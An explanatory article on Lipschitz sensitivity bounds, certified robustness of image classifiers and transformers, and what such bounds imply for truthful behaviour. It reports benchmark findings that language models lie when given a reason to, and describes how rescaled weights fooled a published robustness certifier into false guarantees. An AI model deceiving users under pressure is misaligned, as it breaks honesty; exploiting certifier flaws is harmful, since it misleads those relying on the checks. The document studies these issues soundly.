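# What sensitivity bounds on a neural network can and cannot guarantee about truthful behaviour

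## What is a sensitivity bound, and what is truthful behaviour?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a question, into an output, such as a score for every possible label or a probability for every possible next word. A sensitivity bound on a network is a proven upper limit on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input.

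Interest in such bounds grew out of a security problem. In the early 2010s, researchers found that they could make an otherwise accurate image classifier change its label by altering a photograph too slightly for people to see. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. A small sensitivity bound rules out such changes of label within a known distance. Whether it also gives anyone a reason to believe the network's answers depends a good deal on what "truthful" means.

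### The Lipschitz constant

The usual measure of sensitivity carries the name of the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, who first wrote the condition down in an 1864 study of Fourier series, as Brau, Piras and colleagues recount in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026). A function f satisfies the condition with constant L if, for every pair of inputs u and v,

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L · ‖u − v‖.

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so ‖u − v‖ is the distance between the two inputs. The Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest L for which the inequality holds for every pair of inputs.

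With one variable, the constant is the steepest slope. The function f(x) = 3x + 1 has constant 3, so changing x by 0.1 changes the output by 0.3, wherever x started. The sine function has constant 1. The function x² has no constant on the whole number line, because its slope 2x grows without limit, but on the interval from 0 to 5 it has constant 10.

A bound can be valid without being tight. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve common in neural networks, is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4. Earlier literature gave its Lipschitz constant as 1, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) corrected this to 1/4. Proofs that used 1 as the bound were still valid, but they allowed for four times as much change in the sigmoid's output as can occur.

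The inequality also requires a choice of how to measure distance. Suppose every one of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 by 224 photograph shifts by 0.01. The picture has moved 0.01 if distance is the largest change in any single value, but about 3.9 if it is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The examples below use Euclidean distance.

A classifier's predicted label cannot satisfy a Lipschitz condition, because it jumps from "cat" to "dog" as the input crosses a boundary. Brau and colleagues point out that people who speak of a Lipschitz classifier mean that the scores behind the label satisfy the condition. A bound on the scores lets us calculate a certified radius, a distance from the input within which the predicted class provably stays the same.

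### From one layer to a whole network

Most networks are stacks of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, adds a fixed vector b, and applies a simple function, called an activation function, to each entry of the result. For two inputs u and v, the difference between the outputs before activation is (Wu + b) − (Wv + b) = W(u − v), so b cancels. The sensitivity of this linear part therefore depends only on how much W can stretch a difference between two inputs. The largest factor by which W can stretch a difference is its spectral norm, which equals its largest singular value.

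The matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) sends the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (3, 4) and (0, 5), which both have length 5. It stretches the vector (1, 1) more, from length 1.41 to length 9.49, a factor of 6.71. This is the largest factor for any direction, and it can be calculated from the transpose of W multiplied by W, which has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25). The eigenvalues of that product are 45 and 5, and their square roots, 6.71 and 2.24, are the singular values of W, the largest and smallest factors by which it stretches a vector. The smallest applies to the direction (1, −1). Two inputs 0.1 apart therefore produce outputs between 0.22 and 0.67 apart, depending on the direction in which the inputs differ.

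Activation functions rarely raise the bound much. The most familiar, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, so its constant is 1. Luo and colleagues list a constant of 1 for the hyperbolic tangent and about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU.

Suppose a layer f has constant A and the next layer g has constant B. Two inputs at distance d leave f at most A·d apart, so they leave g at most B·A·d apart. The two layers together therefore have a constant of at most A·B. Repeating this step for every layer shows that the whole network's constant is at most the product of the layers' spectral norms, times the activation constants if any differ from 1.

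The product of the layers' spectral norms is often a loose upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, because the direction one layer stretches most may not be the one the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse, with a ReLU in between. Each layer has spectral norm 2, so the product is 4. But together they leave positive coordinates unchanged and set negative ones to zero, so their Lipschitz constant is 1. Ten such pairs in a row still have constant 1, while the product bound is 4¹⁰, a little over a million.

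*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that computing the true constant is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks, so no method can do it efficiently in general unless P = NP. The product of spectral norms takes little compute, because repeated multiplication by the weight matrix and its transpose finds each norm. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes this product as arguably the most popular bound for large networks, but also as prone to being far too conservative.

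### Four meanings of "truthful"

People may mean any of four properties when they call a model truthful, and a model can have one without another.

Factual accuracy is agreement between what a model says and how the world is. It can be measured by asking the model questions with known answers. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked 36 language models 6,000 such questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. The models had no access to search or other tools. The researchers sorted the replies into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a). Accuracy is the share of correct replies, c / (c + p + i + a).

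A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a language model produces. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and requested an answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

A model can avoid hallucinating without being accurate, because it can decline to answer. A program that replies "I don't know" to every question never hallucinates, but its accuracy is zero. Jackson and colleagues therefore measure a hallucination rate, i / (p + i + a), where i, p and a are the numbers of wrong answers, partial answers and questions left unanswered. This is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. OpenAI's GPT-5 tied for the best accuracy in their test,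 at 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, so it answered about half of all the questions wrongly (81% of the 61% it did not get right). The much smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 26%, so it answered about 22% of all the questions wrongly, less than half as many as GPT-5.

Newer models have not uniformly closed this gap. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, came second in accuracy on a revised version of the test, and its hallucination rate was 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). On that version's leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, also plots knowledge and abstention on separate axes. All six Jais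 models mostly decline to answer when they cannot give the right answer, while two of the three frontier models in the comparison mostly guess.

Truthfulness is easiest to compare between models with equal knowledge. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each matched the facts on 38.80% of questions, but Llama hallucinated on 30.00% and Gemma on 58.67%. They abstained on the rest, about 31% for Llama and under 3% for Gemma. Caution can also leave many questions unanswered, as with GPT-oss-20B, which declined more than half the questions in the same test.

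A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues use the standard comparison with weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. The usual summary measure is expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence.

A model can easily be calibrated without being accurate. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. A model that picks at random among four options and reports 25% confidence is also calibrated, though it is usually wrong. Both lack what *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) calls discrimination, which means having higher confidence on successes than on failures. Conversely,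 a model that is right nine times in ten but always claims certainty is accurate but poorly calibrated, because its confidence is ten percentage points too high.

A model is honest when what it says matches what it internally takes to be true, even if that is false. Measuring honesty therefore requires a way to identify the model's beliefs, and philosophers may reasonably doubt that it has any. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use a working definition of belief. They ask the model about a fact three times in neutral terms, adding two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts, and if the replies agree, they count the common answer as the model's belief. They then give the model a reason to say something false, for instance by having it write a press statement for someone with something to hide, and count a lie if the statement contradicts the belief. They measure accuracy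 separately, by comparing the belief with the facts.

Across 27 models from early 2025, training compute had a rank correlation of 87% with accuracy and −60% with honesty, so models trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but less honest. A later report with a similar measure, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), found Claude 3.7 Sonnet accurate on 86.46% of items but honest under pressure on only 68.99%. A model can also be honest but inaccurate, as when it gives the same wrong answer with or without pressure, such as that the Great Wall was chiefly a symbol.

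### The network against itself, the network against the world

A sensitivity bound such as the Lipschitz inequality involves only two inputs and the network's outputs on them, so anyone with the weights can in principle check it. Accuracy compares the network's answers with the world. Its formula contains c, the number of correct answers, which nobody can count without an answer key. Calibration requires the same key because it depends on how often the network is right. Hallucination also depends on the world, since an output must be false to count as one.

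A model's answer can become false while the model's Lipschitz constant stays the same. Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed the name back in September 2022. A model with frozen weights that answered "Nur-Sultan" throughout 2022 was right until that September and wrong afterwards.

Unlike the other kinds of truthful behaviour, honesty as Ren and colleagues score it is a relational property in the same formal sense as a sensitivity bound. They compare a model's outputs on two prompts, a neutral question and one that rewards a falsehood, without reference to the facts. But these prompts are very different texts, so a limit on change per unit of distance leaves plenty of room for the answer to change between them.

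### Why anyone expects a connection

The expectation has some basis. Three different birthdays for Kalai are evidence that at least two of the answers are wrong, even to a reader who has never heard of him. People judge witnesses the same way, trusting them less when their story changes with each retelling and more when it stays the same under rephrased questions. Ren and colleagues' method measures this consistency, treating a model as having a belief on a point if its replies agree and no belief if they disagree.

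*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) similarly counts consistency (behaving the same way when a task is rerun) and robustness (not failing abruptly when conditions shift) among the dimensions of a reliable system. But it lists predictability, which includes calibration, as a separate dimension that needs its own test.

Some theorists go further and include the connection in their mathematics. Luo and colleagues call Lipschitz continuity "a fundamental principle for building and analyzing trustworthy neural networks". *HalluGuard* (2026) derives an upper bound on the risk of hallucination, partly by assuming that the part of the model that turns text into an internal representation is Lipschitz, so that a few edits to the text change the representation only a little. This assumption is plausible, but alone it limits only how much the representations of two similar texts can differ,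 and the representation of a false sentence can change as little under small edits as that of a true one.

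## How does a bound become a certificate, and how strong are today's certificates?

Users of a classifier usually want to know how far the input can move before the label changes. We can compute a safe distance using only a sensitivity bound and the margin, which is the gap between the two highest scores. A single run of the network gives the margin.

### From a margin to a radius

Suppose an image classifier has Lipschitz constant L = 1. It gives a photograph a score of 0.62 for "cat" and 0.28 for "dog", and every other label scores lower. The margin is 0.34. For "dog" to win, the fall in the cat score and the rise in the dog score must total at least 0.34.

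If the input moves a distance d, the whole list of scores moves at most L·d, so a² + b² is at most (L·d)². Under that limit, a + b is largest when a and b are equal, at L·d/√2 each, which makes their sum √2·L·d. The label therefore cannot change while √2·L·d is smaller than the margin, and so

certified radius = margin / (√2 · L).

In the example, the radius is 0.34/1.41, or about 0.24. At that distance, the worst possible change would lower the cat score and raise the dog score until both were 0.45. The other labels start with lower scores than dog, so the radius covers them too.

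The factor √2 is specific to Euclidean distance. If distance is measured as the largest change in any single value, both scores can move by the full L·d at once, and Brau and colleagues' general theorem uses 2 instead of √2.

A large margin is not evidence of a large radius unless L is known. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten multiplies both the margin and L by ten, so the radius stays the same. Brau and colleagues give an example from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, had a margin of 10.2 on one picture, but changing the picture by a distance of about 0.07 was enough to reduce the margin to zero. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same picture, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

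The certified radius is a lower limit, so the label may well survive larger changes. The radius also guarantees only that the label is stable, not that it is correct. Researchers therefore usually report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size.

### Tighter bounds for one neighbourhood

Because the formula divides by L, a bound that is ten times too high makes the radius ten times too small. The product of the layers' spectral norms can be too high by a much larger factor. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, generated a 30-layer network with random weights and 128 neurons per layer. The product bound was about 30 billion, which is about 20 trillion times the network's actual slope of 0.0015 at the input they studied.

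Part of the gap arises because successive layers stretch different directions, as in the example of the two layers that cancel each other. The product also assumes that every activation function is at its steepest. The hyperbolic tangent has slope 1 at zero, but if a neuron's input stays between 2 and 3, its slope never exceeds about 0.07. A ReLU neuron whose input stays negative has slope 0 and passes no change on.

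A local estimate starts from a ball of inputs around the one of interest and works out how much each first-layer neuron's value can change within it. This gives a range of slopes for each neuron, which tightens the bound on the second layer, and the process repeats layer by layer. Xu and Sivaranjani combine these ranges with semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation over matrices, to account for how the layers' directions line up. They solve one small problem per layer, so computing time grows only in proportion to depth. In the 30-layer network, their best estimates approached the actual slope as the ball shrank. On a small network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the average certified radius was 6.14 times the one from the product bound.

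A local bound holds only inside its ball, so it can't certify a radius larger than the ball's. It also has to be recalculated for each new input. More importantly, no estimate can help if the network is steep near the input, and ordinary training does little to prevent that steepness.

### Building the bound into the network

Alternatively, designers can train a network whose constant is small from the start. They usually aim for L = 1 by giving every layer a constant of at most 1. They favour orthogonal weight matrices (WᵀW = I), whose singular values are all 1, so each matrix preserves the length of every vector. This also makes the product bound much tighter, because no weight matrix stretches some directions more than others.

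Brau and colleagues sort the methods by whether they impose the constraint in the training loss, in the formula for the weights, or in the optimiser.

The simplest method is to add a penalty to the loss. In 2017 Moustapha Cisse and colleagues added a term proportional to ‖WᵀW − I‖², the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I, which is zero only when W is orthogonal. Training balances this term against classification error, so the weights end up close to orthogonal but rarely exactly so. A certificate still requires bounding each layer's norm after training.

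Parameterisation enforces the constraint exactly. The network stores an unconstrained matrix θ and computes W from it with a formula that always gives a permitted matrix, such as W = exp(θ − θᵀ), where exp is the matrix exponential. In two dimensions, θ − θᵀ has rows (0, −a) and (a, 0) for some number a, and its exponential is a rotation by the angle a, so W remains a rotation however training changes a. The drawback is the extra computation needed to evaluate the formula and its derivatives for every layer at every training step.

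With optimisation on the orthogonal manifold, the network stores W itself. The orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all matrices, and an ordinary training step would move W off it. The optimiser therefore removes the part of the step that points off the surface and moves W along the surface by multiplying it by another orthogonal matrix. In two dimensions, this turns W by a further small angle.

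None of these methods produces large margins by itself. As Brau and colleagues point out, a network with L = 1 trained without regard to margins may give valid certificates that are close to zero. One remedy is GloRo, which Klas Leino, Zifan Wang and Matt Fredrikson published in 2021. It adds an extra label meaning "not certified", whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2·L·ε, where ε is the desired radius. The top label beats this extra label exactly when its margin is large enough to certify the radius ε. Training the network to give the correct label the highest score therefore rewards both accuracy and certification.

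### Certifying by adding noise

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, even one whose Lipschitz constant is unknown. It makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise to each, runs the classifier on them, and returns the most common label. The certificate applies to this procedure, called the smoothed classifier, and not to the original network.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p₂ the probability for the runner-up. As Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, set out, the certified radius is

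(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose the original classifier changes its label at a flat boundary a distance t from the input. A noisy copy is on the same side as the input with probability Φ(t/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Applying Φ⁻¹ to that probability gives t/σ, which falls by exactly 1/σ for each unit the input moves straight towards the boundary. No other boundary shape can make it change faster, because the noise averages out sharp jumps in the original classifier.

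Randomized smoothing therefore amounts to a Lipschitz bound. After conversion by Φ⁻¹, each vote probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the original classifier does. The difference between two of them has a constant of at most 2/σ, and dividing the converted margin by 2/σ gives the formula above. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) recounts that early proofs in 2019 used ideas from differential privacy, a theory of how noise protects personal data, and gave valid but smaller radii. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues then used the theory of hypothesis tests to prove the radius above, which is the best possible, and Hadi Salman and colleagues derived the same radius from a Lipschitz property.

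This certificate holds only with a stated confidence, because nobody can compute p₁ and p₂ exactly for a large network. The procedure estimates them from a finite number of noisy copies and uses a cautious lower limit for p₁. If all of 1,000 copies get the same label and the permitted error rate is 0.1%, we can conclude only that p₁ is at least 0.993. Taking p₂ to be at most 1 − p₁, this gives a radius of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. Using 100,000 unanimous copies takes a hundred times as much computing and increases the radius by about half, to 1.91.

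The statistics are also easy to get wrong. Delattre and colleagues found that some earlier methods had divided the permitted error rate incorrectly among the classes, so their stated confidence was not justified. The standard correction divides the rate by the number of classes, which is very cautious when there are a thousand classes. Delattre and colleagues make the correction less cautious by pooling the unlikely classes into a few groups.

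### How large are the radii?

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that smoothing and Lipschitz networks give the best results for Euclidean distance. Lipschitz networks long performed poorly on large data sets, and most had 32 million parameters or fewer. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled a Lipschitz network to two billion parameters.

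LipNeXt optimises its weight matrices on the orthogonal manifold. Each update uses a matrix exponential, which a few terms of a series usually approximate well because the training steps are small. Once per pass through the data, the optimiser resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one to remove accumulated error. The design leaves out attention, the central operation of transformers, because its sensitivity is hard to bound. To combine information from neighbouring parts of the image, LipNeXt instead shifts some of its features by one position up, down, left or right. A shift only rearranges numbers, so it preserves distances exactly. Hu and colleagues prove that a filter that acts on one channel at a time and wraps around at the image's edges preserves all distances only if it is a shift, with or without a change of sign. Removing the shifts from one version cut its CIFAR-10 accuracy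 from 85.0% to 62.2%.

The activation function takes the absolute value of some entries (three-quarters by default) and leaves the rest unchanged, so it has constant 1, as does the final pooling step. The whole network therefore has L = 1.

The table gives results for models trained with extra computer-generated images. BRO is an earlier orthogonal parameterisation, and CIFAR-100 is a similar collection with 100 classes. The last three columns give certified robust accuracy at each radius.

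| Model and data set | Accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRO, CIFAR-10 | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| BRO, CIFAR-100 | 61.6% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 27.2% |
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-100 | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |

LipNeXt gained 5.5 percentage points of ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, but only 1.3 points of certified robust accuracy at the largest radius. Without the generated pictures, a model with 256 million parameters had higher ordinary accuracy than one with 64 million, but lower certified robust accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this drop to overfitting on a small data set.

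On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the largest LipNeXt model reached 41.0% accuracy and 22.4% certified robust accuracy at radius 1. The earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison reached 18.8% and 14.2%. A separate LipNeXt model, trained for the smaller radius of 36/255, reached 57.0% accuracy and 41.2% certified robust accuracy at that radius. Training for the larger radius lowered ordinary accuracy by 16 percentage points.

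These radii are small. Computers usually store each colour value in a picture as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the radii apply after dividing by 255, so a radius of 36/255 allows a single colour value to change by 36 levels if the others stay the same. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and a change spread evenly over all of them can move each by only 0.65 of a level. With the same even spread, radii of 72/255 and 108/255 allow 1.3 and 1.95 levels per value.

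Even a radius of 1 on ImageNet allows a change of only 0.66 of a level in each of the 150,528 colour values of a 224 by 224 photograph, if the change is spread equally. Brightening the whole photograph by one level moves it a distance of 1.52, and turning one black pixel white moves it 1.73, so both changes fall outside the certified region. People would hardly notice either change, and the classifier's label would probably stay the same, but a certificate of radius 1 doesn't guarantee that.

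No later Lipschitz network appears to have overtaken LipNeXt by late 2026. But LipNeXt's ImageNet comparison covers only other Lipschitz networks, not smoothing, which has had more success at that scale. Hu and colleagues object that smoothing's certificates can be wrong, though usually at rates below 0.1%, and that each image requires thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reduces the second problem by calculating the effect of noise on a locally linear approximation of the model. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, this gave higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and made certification nearly ten times faster.

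### When the certifier is wrong

All of these figures depend on the program computing the radius correctly. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports three flaws that an attacker could exploit in the published code for GloRo.

The most dramatic involved networks with very small weights. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST classifier, with no protection against adversarial examples, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer while doubling those in its last. These changes cancel out, so the classifier behaved as before. But the code now calculated far too small a Lipschitz constant, and gave the model a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the images the code had certified, out of 10,000 in the test set.

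The cause was a safeguard against division by zero. The code estimated each layer's spectral norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and its transpose. After each round, the code was meant to rescale the vector to length 1 by dividing it by its length, but the safeguard added a billionth to the divisor. When the weights were tiny, the vector's length was much less than a billionth, so rescaling left it much shorter than 1 and the estimate came out too low.

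Another flaw made the code certify, at any radius, any input whose scores were all equal, even though such an input lies on a boundary between labels. In the last flaw, rounding made the computed constant zero when the weights were small enough, which implies an infinite radius.

Even correctly written power iteration can overstate a radius. It measures how much W stretches the current vector, which is never more than the spectral norm, so the estimate approaches the true value from below. Take the earlier matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), whose spectral norm is 6.71. Starting from (1, 0), the estimate is 5.00, and after one step it is 6.67, so a program that stops early divides the margin by too small a constant. Starting from (1, −1), the direction this matrix stretches least, the estimate stays at 2.24 however long the program runs. Small errors also compound across layers. If the estimate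 for each of 30 layers is 1% too low, the certified radius is 35% too large.

Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above. Each step replaces the current matrix by its transpose multiplied by itself. After the last step, the method takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, then one further square root for each step taken. For the same matrix, it gives 7.07 before the first step and 6.73 after one step. Stopping early with this method makes the radius too small, which is safe.

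The certifier is written in Dafny, a programming language that can check a proof that code meets its specification. On an MNIST model at radius 0.3, the verified program certified 95.74% of test images, nearly the same as the 95.76% that the GloRo code certified on the same model. Adversarial attacks showed that the true figure was at most 97.46%.

But the verified program handles only simple, fully connected ReLU networks. It took 19 hours to compute the bounds for a small CIFAR-10 model, which had a certified robust accuracy of 35.95% at a radius of 0.141. LipNeXt reaches 81.7% at essentially the same radius, without a verified certifier.

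Tobler and colleagues' proof leaves a further gap because it assumes the network calculates with exact real numbers, while actual networks round at every step. Rounding may matter more for LipNeXt, which trains in a 16-bit number format to save time. Brau and colleagues caution that whether LipNeXt's constant is valid therefore depends on the arithmetic used throughout the whole process, not only in the final certification step.

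## Can a language model be given a useful bound?

The certificates so far are for image classifiers, and LipNeXt, the largest of the Lipschitz networks, gets its bound partly by leaving out attention. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which use attention in every layer. Another problem is that a tiny change to a sentence can reverse its meaning, which rarely happens with images.

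### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding. An attention layer then replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors. To choose the weights, the layer gives every pair of tokens a score. In the standard design, it passes both tokens' vectors through weight matrices and takes the dot product of the two results, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1.

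An ordinary layer multiplies its input by fixed numbers, so its slope is bounded. The dot product in attention multiplies one part of the input by another, so its slope grows with the input, as the slope of x² does. Dot-product attention therefore has no Lipschitz constant over unrestricted inputs, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*.

The problem already appears when each token is a single number and all the weight matrices equal 1. Consider a text of three tokens with values t, c and −c. When t is 0, the first token's score with every token is 0, so the three attention weights are equal and its output is the average, 0. If t rises slightly, c gains weight and −c loses it, so the output moves towards c. The slope at t = 0 is (2c² + 1)/3, which is 1 for c = 1, 67 for c = 10 and 6,667 for c = 100. Because the slope grows without limit as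 c increases, no fixed L holds for every c. With c = 100, raising t from 0 to 0.1 moves the output from 0 to almost exactly 100.

Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2 under every p-norm, including Euclidean distance, so softmax is not the cause. For example, two tokens with equal scores each get a weight of 0.5. Raising one score by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 changes the weights to 0.55 and 0.45, so the weights move almost exactly half as far as the scores. Many earlier papers had assumed a constant of 1, which is valid but loose, and one had given 1/4, which is too low. Nair's measurements on two language models, GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B, came close to 1/2, so real attention scores nearly reach the worst case for softmax.

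A language model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length, so it has finitely many possible inputs. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that the lack of a constant on unbounded inputs is therefore not a major obstacle. But Kim and colleagues had already warned that we can know a constant exists without knowing anything about its size. In the example above, limiting every token to values between −100 and 100 still leaves a constant of at least 6,667 for a single layer. In a deep network, the range of inputs to each layer also depends on the weights of all earlier layers.

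### Replacing the dot product

Kim and colleagues suggest scoring two tokens by the negative of their squared distance. In the example, a token at 0 then gives tokens at 10 and −10 a weight of about e⁻¹⁰⁰, so distant tokens can no longer change the output much. This attention has a Lipschitz constant if both tokens in a pair pass through the same weight matrix, which guarantees that every token scores highest with itself.

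The bound still grows with the length of the text. Increasing the length from a thousand tokens to a million multiplies the bound by about 73 if distance is Euclidean, but only a little more than doubles it if distance is the largest change in any single number.

The change did little harm to accuracy in a small test of predicting the next character of English text. The best standard transformer had a loss of 1.017 (lower is better), and the best distance-based one had a loss of 1.008 but needed 12 layers instead of 8. Dividing each attention layer by its bound, which brings the layer's constant down to 1 or less, raised the best loss to 1.029 and required 16 layers.

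Another replacement, used in LipsFormer, scores tokens by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The cosine always lies between −1 and 1, so large vectors no longer produce large scores. But Nair's improved bound for cosine attention still has a term that grows with the square of the number of tokens. A tiny change can also reverse the direction of a very short vector and move the cosine from 1 to −1. Implementations normally prevent this by adding a small constant when they divide by the vector's length. LipsFormer's official code may set that constant to zero, which would leave the network with no bound.

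Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, design an attention layer that subtracts a weighted average from each token's vector. This is a step downhill on a bowl-shaped function, and if the step is short enough, it never moves two points further apart. When the surrounding text is fixed, the layer therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in the token it is updating, however long the text. They also prove that transformers built from these layers can approximate any function that obeys the same limits. But editing a prompt changes the surrounding text for every other token, and for that change they prove only that some finite constant exists.

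### A bound of 10 and a bound of 10²⁶⁴

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) report the most direct test of what a bounded language model can do. They capped the norm of every weight matrix throughout training and found that the choice of optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, matters a good deal.

The usual optimiser, AdamW, puts no limit on the spectral norm of a single update. A newer optimiser, Muon, adjusts each update so that its singular values are all about equal, then multiplies it by a small learning rate η. One step can therefore raise a matrix's norm by at most η. Weight decay, an older technique, multiplies every weight by 1 − λη at each step. With Muon, the choice of λ sets a strict cap on the norm, because a norm w stops growing once w = w(1 − λη) + η, which happens at w = 1/λ.

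Newhouse and colleagues also tried stricter methods. Spectral normalisation divides a whole matrix by its norm. Their own "spectral soft cap" mainly lowers the largest singular values. It replaces each singular value x with y = x − αx³, then replaces y with y + αy³. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 1 falls to 0.973, while one of 0.1 hardly changes. In 2,400 training runs on small networks, Muon consistently gave lower loss and lower bounds than AdamW. In one pair of CIFAR-10 classifiers, both about 45% accurate, the network trained with Muon and the soft cap had a bound of 15.2, while the one trained with AdamW had a bound of 7,618.8. The Muon network also kept more of its accuracy under attack.

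Capping a transformer's weights isn't enough to give a useful bound, because a transformer adds each layer's output to its input. Even if each layer has a constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2, and twelve such layers together can have a constant of 4,096. Newhouse and colleagues instead took a weighted average of input and output, which keeps the constant at 1. They also divided the attention scores by a larger number than usual, so that attention has a constant of at most 1 as long as its inputs stay small. They removed layer normalisation, which usually keeps a transformer's internal values in range.

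Their bound comes from two passes through the network. The first calculates how large each layer's values could become, given the weight norms. The second uses those sizes to bound each attention layer and combines the results layer by layer. They measure the size of a token's vector by its root mean square. To measure the distance between two texts, they take the root mean square of the difference between the two token vectors at each position and use the largest.

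A small transformer with a bound below 2 correctly predicted 60% of tokens in Shakespeare's text. A harder test used a model with 145 million parameters and text from the internet.

| Model | Bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Weight norms capped at 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Weight norms capped at 8, soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
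| Weight norms capped at 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |
| LipsFormer | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 61 |

Keeping the sensitivity bound at 10 reduced accuracy by almost half. Matching the baseline required four times as much training text and a bound of 10²⁶⁴.

A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to certify anything of practical use. If the top token leads the runner-up by a score of 10, the certified radius is at most about 10⁻²⁶³. For comparison, the common 64-bit number format can't represent changes much smaller than 10⁻¹⁶ to a number near 1. Replacing any token moves the input much further than the radius, so the certificate covers only the original text. The bound also allows two inputs at distance 1 to produce outputs up to 10²⁶⁴ apart, although the largest activation in the model was 160.

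Even a bound of 10 guarantees little about the effect of changing a word. Embeddings in that model have size at most 1, and two embeddings of size 1 at right angles are 1.41 apart. The bound therefore allows swapping one for the other to move the outputs by 14, as much as the largest activation Newhouse and colleagues recorded in the model.

The bound is huge because the calculation, like the product of spectral norms, assumes the worst case at every layer, and also assumes that the values entering attention are as large as they could be. The model's actual sensitivity may be much lower. With weight norms capped at 1, these assumptions loosen the bound only slightly. With a cap of 16, the two matrices in a single feed-forward block can together stretch a difference by a factor of 256, and the excess compounds with depth.

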